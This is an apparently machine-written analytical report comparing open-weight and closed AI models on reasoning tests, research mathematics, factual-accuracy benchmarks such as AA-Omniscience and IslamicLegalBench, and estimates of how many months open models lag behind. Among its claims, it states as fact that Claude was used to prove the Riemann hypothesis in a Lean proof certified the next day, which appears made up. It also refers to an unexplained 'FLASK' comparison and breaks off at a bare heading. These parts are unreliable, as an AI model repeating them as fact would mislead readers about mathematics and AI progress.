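CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations, to sum up each model in one number. The method gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty δ. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI computed the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results from 35 models and 16 tests.

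On CAISI's published scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that its model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

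The eight-month figure describes general ability, and reasoning is only part of that. The five subject areas had equal weight, so cybersecurity and software engineering made up two fifths of the total. The formula also assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. Opus 4.6 had a higher overall ability than DeepSeek V4 Pro but did worse on all three contests, and a single number per model hides this difference. Closed models are also uneven across subjects. Epoch AI publishes a similar index with separate figures by subject, and Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

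CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model, found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and far below GPT-5.5's 78.0%. CAISI did not report an ARC-AGI-2 score for GLM-5.2. Later that month, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered hacking ability rather than general reasoning.

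### Newer results on the ARC puzzles

Small teams have since done very well on ARC-AGI-2 with open software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on a private set of puzzles in the ARC Prize contest, whose results came out on 4 December. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. All the winning programs are open-source and run without an internet connection. But the teams built them for this contest, so we can't infer much from their scores about how an open-weight chat model would do on the same puzzles.

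The Foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in a small interactive world without explaining the rules or the goal. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000, using the Foundation's standard software, which lets the model keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but Faisal noted that it needed a special set-up to do so. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the software around the model.

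### Consistency over repeated tries

A model with a 90% chance of being right on each independent try has a 43% chance of being right on all eight tries (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). For a model with a 95% chance on each try, the figure is 66%, so a 5-point gap on a single try becomes a 23-point gap over eight.

This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true. If the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly is *p*ᵢ, the share of questions it gets right on all *k* tries is the average of *p*ᵢᵏ. For a given average accuracy, that share is lowest when the chances are all equal and highest when the model always solves some questions and always fails the rest. A model that averages 90% could therefore get anywhere from 43% to 90% of the questions right on all eight tries.

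The range is wide enough to reverse a ranking. A closed model that averages 95%, with its errors spread evenly across questions and tries, would get 66% of the questions right on all eight tries. An open-weight model that averages 90% because it always fails the same tenth of the questions would get 90% right on all eight.

The same uncertainty applies to CAISI's GPQA Diamond scores for real models. GLM-5.2 averaged 91.4%, so the share of questions it would answer correctly on all of eight tries could be anywhere from 49% to 91%. For GPT-5.5, which averaged 95.5%, the range is 69% to 96%. CAISI published only averages, so we can't tell which model is more consistent without results for each question over many tries.

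Scattered errors are also easier to correct. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to about 97%, though this doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so three short answers from Kimi can cost less than one from Astra. However, Artificial Analysis found Kimi very wordy, using 150 million tokens in its tests against a median of 87 million, which reduces the saving.

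### Proofs and research mathematics

Open-weight models can write good proofs for contest problems. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades to train a second model to write proofs. They also trained the second model to judge its own proofs so that it could find and fix mistakes before finishing. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. DeepSeek published the weights in November 2025.

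Olympiad problems are meant to be solvable by students in a few hours, but research problems have no such guarantee and may need ideas from several fields. For First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems each made one attempt at every problem, within 24 hours and without human help. About thirty experts then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Wrong proofs lost points, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong proof.

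GPT-6 Astra, run alone at its highest reasoning setting, solved seven problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several closed models many times and checks their output, solved nine for $1,888. Humanize, the program built on Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run, and all its submissions contained major errors. The referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

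The test had only ten problems, but bad luck is unlikely to explain a score of zero. A system that could solve 30% of such problems would fail all ten only about 3% of the time. It is more plausible that Humanize was a poor match for Kimi K3, and that Kimi K3 would have scored above zero with a better program. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had extra training, might also have done better, but it came out after the test. First Proof considers the gap so large that it will test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027, to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

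This weakness showed little in general averages. Later in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5's 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Several of the index's ten tests measure office work, coding or factual recall, and none requires a model to prove a new theorem. A model can therefore rank near the top and still be poor at research mathematics.

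A Kimi model did have one success in research mathematics in November, reported by 郑 (2026) in *姚期智杨植麟首次联手给 AI 出的博士级题目，Kimi 多画出了「关键一条边」*. The task was to connect 124 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a quadrilateral. The previous record was 629 lines, and Kimi found an arrangement with 630. A computer can check such an arrangement almost instantly, so a model can try many candidates and keep the best. It is much harder to check whether a long proof in ordinary language is correct.

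Closed models have solved problems far harder than First Proof's. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

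In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

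Neither achievement came from a test also given to open-weight models, so neither measures the gap. But OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that scores for public models understate closed developers' lead, because outsiders could not test the model that wrote the manuscripts.

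## How do open and closed models compare on factual accuracy?

The best closed models answer many more factual questions correctly than the best open-weight ones. On a test of expert knowledge without web search, the open-weight Kimi K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly in July 2026, while Claude Fable 5, a closed model already on sale at the time, answered 65%. But when they can't answer correctly, some open-weight models are more likely to admit it than closed models that get far more questions right. The size of the gap therefore depends on how a test scores wrong answers and abstentions.

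### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose a model has to give the year of the Treaty of Kiel and can only narrow it down to four equally likely years. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 25 points and make about 75 false statements, while one that always answers "I don't know" will score zero and make no false statements.

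Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the way benchmarks are scored helps hallucination persist. As *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument, most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention, which reinforces overconfidence during post-training. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising false answers heavily and giving partial credit for an honest "I don't know".

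*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test, FiqhQA, which has 960 questions and answers about Islamic worship. How the models rank on it depends heavily on whether you count correct answers or errors. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, with 46% right in English, but it seldom abstained and so gave many confident wrong answers. A Gemini model got only 1% wrong, but it abstained on 90% of the questions, so it isn't much use either.

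### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure what a model knows and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documents and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. One draft question asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the program added the court and the year. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer concerns the document rather than Python itself. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field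 could answer, so they also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

The model being tested has no search engine or reference material. It is told the topic, to give only the answer, and that it is better to say it doesn't know than to answer incorrectly. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, grades the answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades agreed with human grades better than those of the other models they tried.

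One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and 28.0 is incorrect. A response of "I don't know" followed by two possible answers counts as an abstention, even if one is right.

### The three formulas

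Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number partially correct, *i* the number incorrect and *a* the number of abstentions. AA-Omniscience gives three results:

- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The next table applies the formulas to two imaginary models that are each asked 100 questions and give no partially correct answers.

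| | Guessing model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 30 |
| Incorrect | 50 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 30% |
| Net score | −10 | +10 |
| Hallucination rate | 83% (50 of 60) | 29% (20 of 70) |

The model that guesses answers more questions correctly, but the cautious model has the higher net score because each wrong answer cancels out a right one. Under this rule, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

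The size of the penalty is a judgement and can decide the ranking. If the penalty for a wrong answer were a third of a point, the two models would tie at 23.3, and with any smaller penalty the guessing model would rank higher. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might use half a point.

The scoring can also reward abstention too much. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. In practice, even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

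The hallucination rate has a similar weakness when read alone. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model with about a billion parameters can't hold much expert knowledge, so it must have declined nearly every question.

Any two of the three measures give the third. If accuracy and the hallucination rate are fractions, the net score is 100 × (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)). For the cautious model, that is 100 × (0.30 − 0.286 × 0.70), or 10. The formula is useful because Artificial Analysis often publishes only two of the three measures for a given model.

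### The launch results of November 2025

The questions were very hard for the models of the time, and only three of the 36 scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates of 81% and 64% reduced their net scores to about −10 and about zero, respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer questions right, 36%, but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it guessed less, with a hallucination rate of 48% (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

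Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%. It answered only 16% of the questions correctly but still had a higher net score than GPT-5.

Among open-weight models, Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B beat Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on factual accuracy, although Kimi was much stronger on general tests. Two other open-weight models, MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also did well on general tests but did badly on factual accuracy because they guessed so often. Good reasoning results were therefore a poor guide to factual reliability.

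A closed model was best in every field, but which one varied. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

A model that guessed heavily could still rank first if its accuracy was high enough. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a closed model, later took first place with a net score of 13. The Batch's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports its accuracy as 54% and its hallucination rate as 88%.

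### Open-weight models in 2026

In April 2026, the gap between open and closed models was much more visible in factual accuracy than in general performance. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the two best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 points on its general index, against 60 for GPT-5.5. On AA-Omniscience, Kimi K2.6 had a net score of 6, MiMo V2.5 Pro had 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had −10. Among the closed models, GPT-5.5 had 20, Claude Opus 4.7 had 26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 33. A point on the index isn't equivalent to a point of net score, but all three closed models were well ahead of all three open-weight ones on AA-Omniscience.

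In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 18 for Kimi K3. The next table shows how several models reached their scores on the original version of the test. The sign ≈ marks a figure calculated from the other two in its row.

| Model | Kind | Date of result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | January 2026 | ≈ 32% | 64% | −11 |
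| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open-weight | April 2026 | ≈ 23% | 25% | +4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | April 2026 | 33% | 39% | +6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 57% | ≈ 86% | +20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July 2026 | 46% | 51% | +18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | September 2026 | 67% | ≈ 73% | +43 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro had the third-lowest hallucination rate of all the models, open or closed, that Artificial Analysis listed in April. But it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5, which hardly ever abstained. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same net score, which hides the fact that GPT-5.5 answered 11 percentage points more of the questions correctly and Kimi K3 gave fewer wrong answers.

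The hallucination rates in the table also make Kimi K3 look misleadingly trustworthy compared with Claude Fable 5.1, because they leave out the questions a model gets right. Out of 100 questions, Fable got 67 right and about 24 wrong, so about 74% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right. Kimi K3 got 46 right and about 28 wrong, or about 62%. Fable guessed more often when it didn't know, but it got so many questions right that its answers were still more reliable.

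### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Kimi K3's July score of 18 therefore can't be compared with the new results.

Closed models took the top three places on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page: Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Scores on the published questions almost exactly match scores on the private ones.

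From these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Carbon's lead depends on the full-point penalty for wrong answers. If only half a point were deducted, Carbon would score about 56 and Fable about 57, too small a difference to rank them. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy must have been below 50%, since it would otherwise have been among the top three on net score.

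In 2025, the models with the best factual recall also guessed a great deal, but Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can have strong recall without guessing so often. It gives wrong answers far less often than MiMo V2.5 Pro did on the earlier version of the test, and it recalls much more. If closed models are becoming cautious too, open-weight developers can't count on caution alone to make up for weaker recall.

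Artificial Analysis no longer uses the net score in its general index. Instead, it gives accuracy 10% of the weight and a low hallucination rate 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon still scores higher than Fable 5.1 on these two components combined, with about 10.3 of the 15 available points against about 8.4.

### Why larger models recall more

Jackson and colleagues plotted results for open-weight models against their size and found that accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, as one would expect if larger models hold more facts. The net score did not follow size closely, because larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than models of similar size and some larger ones.

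Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi models fit the same pattern. In January, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 64% for Kimi K2.5, down from 74% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The rate for Kimi K2.6 was 39%. Accuracy rose by only about one point from K2.5 to K2.6, so nearly all of the 17-point improvement in net score came from guessing less.

Kimi K3 is almost three times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its accuracy jumped to 46%, but its hallucination rate went back up to 51%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a net score 16 points below that of the smaller Kimi K2.6.

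These comparisons suggest that developers can reduce guessing by training a model of the same size differently, but that large gains in recall are harder to get without a larger model. Part of the gap between open and closed models may therefore come from size, as in FLASK. The comparisons are not controlled, however, because Moonshot also changed its training methods and data from one model to the next.

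### Facts and reasoning in Islamic law

IslamicLegalBench tests recall and reasoning in Islamic law. A specialist in the field drew 271 questions and answers from 38 books written over about 1,200 years, and Elmahjub and colleagues turned them into 718 test items of 13 kinds. For some items, the model must name a book's author, and for others it must give the reasoning behind a ruling. To limit contamination, the researchers favoured books that people rarely discuss online.

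The paper covers tests of four closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4) and five open-weight ones (DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 8B). OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with the specialist's. Two other experts marked 140 answers separately, and their marks agreed well with o3's and with each other's. The paper dates from February 2026, but all nine models are from 2025 or earlier.

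Elmahjub and colleagues define hallucination differently from AA-Omniscience, as the share of *all* answers that were either wrong or partly right with something invented. They put the gap between the "top" closed and open-weight models at 13.32 percentage points, but the next table shows that the result depends heavily on which models are averaged. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each model, using prompts that included worked examples. The larger open-weight models are DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B.

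| | Four closed models | Three larger open-weight models | gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 64% | 50% | 32% |
| Hallucinated | 24% | 35% | 58% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of answers not fully correct | 67% | 69% | 86% |
| False premises accepted | 15% | 50% | 79% |

The five open-weight models have an average hallucination rate of 44%, 20 points above the closed models'. Without the two smallest open-weight models, the gap is about 11 points.

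The measure in the third row is the most similar to AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, and on it the closed models and the larger open-weight ones are nearly equal. Both groups invented something in about two thirds of the answers they failed to get fully right. The larger open-weight models hallucinated more overall because they knew fewer of the answers. The models rarely abstained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often, on 3.7% of the items.

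The results on separate tasks also suggest that the gap is in recall. When asked for the author of a book, the closed models were right 77% to 90% of the time and the three larger open-weight models 48% to 58%. DeepSeek R1 was much worse than the closed models at naming authors, but it scored 76% on 63 questions about the reasoning behind a ruling, within the closed models' range of 71% to 78%.

These averages can mislead because Elmahjub and colleagues gave every kind of task the same weight, so five questions comparing schools of law count for as much as 267 questions about whether a given book discusses a given concept. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, scored 98% on the 267 questions, ahead of GPT-5's 94%. These are yes-or-no questions, and if most of the right answers were yes, a model that always answered yes would score very well.

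Other evidence also suggests that the weaker models agreed too readily. Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 51 questions that each contained a false statement. One asked for the eight conditions of a salam contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later, but the source gives only six. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, including some it made up.

Every open-weight model accepted more of these false premises than any closed model did. Of the 51 premises, Grok 4 accepted 13, the most of any closed model, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 21, the fewest of any open-weight model. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from suggestibility and how much from missing knowledge, because a model can't correct a false claim about a book it has no information about.

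### How far do search tools narrow the gap?

Search should narrow the gap most on questions that a single, easily found page can answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing, and one that overestimates its own knowledge may not search at all. They suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku may work well with search tools because, although it has relatively little stored knowledge, it often recognises this.

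Suzgun and colleagues tested six closed models with web search on questions about the day's news, as The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* reports. On each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they posed 150 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports in six languages. The models generally answered accurately, especially in English, and their errors usually came from retrieving an unhelpful article. The study doesn't directly compare closed models with open-weight ones. But if retrieval is the weakest step, a good search engine could make up for much of an open-weight model's weaker recall.

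Accuracy can depend heavily on the search system, as commercial tools for lawyers show. Elmahjub and colleagues cite a study by Magesh and colleagues of products that retrieve legal documents before answering. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, the baseline, was accurate on 49% and hallucinated on 43%, so Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 but also gave fewer accurate answers. The two products differed in accuracy by 23 points, more than the 19-point difference in unaided recall between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the choice of search system may affect accuracy as much as the choice between an open and a closed model.

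## How many months behind are open models, and is the gap closing?

Most estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the best public closed ones in general ability. By one measure, the lag was 93 days on 3 December. Open models have closed much of the gap in coding, but analysts who average over many tests find no steady narrowing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how analysts measure the gap.

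### Score gap and lag

The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. The invented timeline below shows both, with the last column giving the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score.

| Date | Event | Best closed | Best open | Score gap | Lag |
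|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Closed model A scores 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 1 May | Closed model B scores 110 | 110 | – | – | – |
| 1 July | Open model X scores 100 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 6 months |
| 1 September | Closed model C scores 120 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 8 months |
| 1 October | Open model Y scores 110 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 5 months |
| 1 December | No release | 120 | 110 | 10 | 7 months |

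Model C doubles the score gap on 1 September, but the lag would have reached eight months that day even without it. Nobody releases a model between October and December, so the score gap stays at 10 points while the lag grows by two months. Someone comparing December with July could accurately say either that the gap was unchanged in points or that it had grown by a month.

### Looking back and looking forward

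On 1 December, the best open model in the table matches closed model B, which is seven months old, so looking backward, open models are seven months behind. The gap can also be measured forward, as the time from the release of C, today's best closed model, until an open model matches it. C is three months old and still unmatched, so that gap will be more than three months, but it could be four or fourteen.

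*how far behind are open models*, a 2026 post by the people who run a private coding test called WeirdML, illustrates the difference with two models. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. A forward-looking analysis would date this 4.3-month gap to September 2024, and a backward-looking one would date it to January 2025.

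The date used to plot each catch-up affects the apparent trend. If an analyst uses the closed model's release date, the most recent months will contain only closed models that open ones matched quickly, because open models haven't yet caught up with the others. The lag will seem to be shrinking even if nothing has changed. Using the open model's release date avoids this problem, so the post takes this backward-looking view, as do the other estimates below.

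### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a lag in general ability requires a single scale, but few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The approach resembles the item response theory that CAISI applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it uses a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its answers to single questions, and it assigns each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty.

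Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If a model has capability *C*, and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *α*, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The slope determines how fast the score changes around the point where capability equals difficulty. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI (the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% and 72%. Rising from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability sharply, but only over a narrow range.

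Epoch fits the index to all the benchmark scores at once, and models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. This lets Epoch compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they have no benchmark in common. A model needs at least four usable benchmark results to get an index score.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. A rise from 140 to 150 should represent as large an improvement as one from 100 to 110. According to Epoch AI, 5 points at the index's launch corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete half the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

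Scores also change when Epoch adds data and refits the index. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in May 2026 and 161.7 in September. Comparing scores from different editions can therefore produce a gap that isn't real.

### Four months or six?

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the index to measure the lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the number of days since that date, and the headline figure is the average of these daily lags.

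Every score is an estimate, so Edwards and Emberson used the bootstrap, a standard way of measuring uncertainty, to decide whether one model was "significantly better" than another. They resampled the benchmark results at random, allowing the same result to be drawn more than once, and fitted the whole index again. They repeated this many times and compared each open model with each earlier leader within the same refit. They counted an open model as having caught up with a leader if it scored higher than that leader in at least 5% of the refits.

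By this rule, open models lagged by an average of four months. According to Epoch AI, the lag would be six months if an open model's best-estimate score had to exceed the closed model's. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The measured lag depends on which rule is used. Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in the May edition. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind at release. But if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the refits, the two count as level, and the lag is counted from the release of the first clearly better closed model. The next candidate was GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, so the lag would be at most 130 days.

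The 5% rule is generous to open models because failing to show that one model is better doesn't show that the two are equal. A model can win 5% of the refits more easily when there is less evidence about it, so a poorly tested open model could "catch up" only because its ability is uncertain.

### Do the points and the months agree?

Dividing the score gap by the rate of progress gives a check on the lag. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap corresponds to about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12), and the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to six to a little over nine months.

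The 8-point score gap therefore agrees fairly well with the strict lag of six months but not with the headline lag of four, in which time the frontier rises only 4.7 points. The most likely reason is the 5% rule, under which Epoch calculates the lag as if an open model had caught up when it is still a few points behind. The score gap includes no such allowance, so "four months" and "8 points" are not the same quantity in different units.

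The 14-point trend comes from the September edition of the index, but the May scores give nearly the same answer. In May, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 9.4 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months before it. That is about 13 points a year, so 8 points again corresponds to a little over seven months.

Converting a score gap into months works for averages but can fail on a particular day. In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, a gap of about 5 points, or 4.4 months at the trend rate. But the strict lag was six months, because GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed model to outscore Kimi K3, came out on 5 March. The score gap had stopped growing because no closed model in the data had beaten Fable 5 since its release on 9 June, but the strict lag kept increasing with each day that passed.

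### The lag in December 2026

Raschka measured the lag on a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable for comparisons over time because its tests change between versions. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the time from the day a public closed model first matched or beat its score to the day the open model's weights became public.

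Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, about level with Claude Fable 5.1, and was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. Its score had not changed, but another 29 days had passed since Fable 5.1's release without a better open model. Amazon Ergo, which scored 323, was 175 days behind on its release on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

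A lag of this kind grows steadily until someone releases a better open model, then drops. If open developers released a new leader every four months, each two months behind at release, the lag would range from two to six months and average four. A chart that plotted the lag only on release days would show a constant two months. Raschka's release-day figures will therefore usually be lower than a daily average of the same data.

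Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release day, the shortest lag of the releases Raschka lists, though only by a week. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek R1 130 days. Raschka's rule doesn't allow for statistical error, so the nearest comparison in Epoch's work is the strict lag of six months. The difference between Epoch's six months in the spring and Raschka's three in December may not reflect rapid progress, because the indexes contain different tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only a month old in December. In November, just before its release, the best open model on Raschka's index would have been much further behind.

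Both figures describe general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a longer lag of six to seven months on tests of hacking ability.

### Has the lag fallen since 2024?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind. TIME reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Comparing these estimates with today's figures may exaggerate how much the gap has shrunk, because later indexes place the same Llama model much closer to the frontier of its time. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, and in October 2025 Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of summer 2024.

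The estimates differ so much because the best closed models' scores barely rose in those years. In Epoch's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, a rise of less than 4 points in 15 months. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0, with a 90% interval of 124.7 to 130.8. At the bottom of that range it is no better than GPT-4 and is 16 months behind, while at the top it beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet and isn't behind. When closed models improve slowly, a small error in a score becomes a large error in the lag, so the old estimate of a year is weak evidence that the lag has since shrunk.

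Epoch's later estimates point slightly toward a wider gap, but the difference between them is too small, and their methods too different, to show that it widened. The October 2025 analysis found an average lag of about three months since January 2023, and the May 2026 analysis found four, which Edwards and Emberson call slightly larger than before. The earlier figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so four months is well within its margin of error. In 2025 Epoch averaged over score levels, measuring how long open models took to reach each one, whereas in 2026 it averaged over days. The two averages can differ even for the same models.

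Missing test results can also distort the most recent part of a trend. In October 2025, the best open model with an ECI score was an updated DeepSeek R1, at 139.6, more than 10 points behind GPT-5. Epoch warned that the gap probably looked too large because it had not yet tested enough of the newer open models. By the May 2026 edition, new results and refitting had cut the apparent gap by more than half. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released in July 2025 scored 145.8, about 4 points behind GPT-5.

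### A line that reached zero

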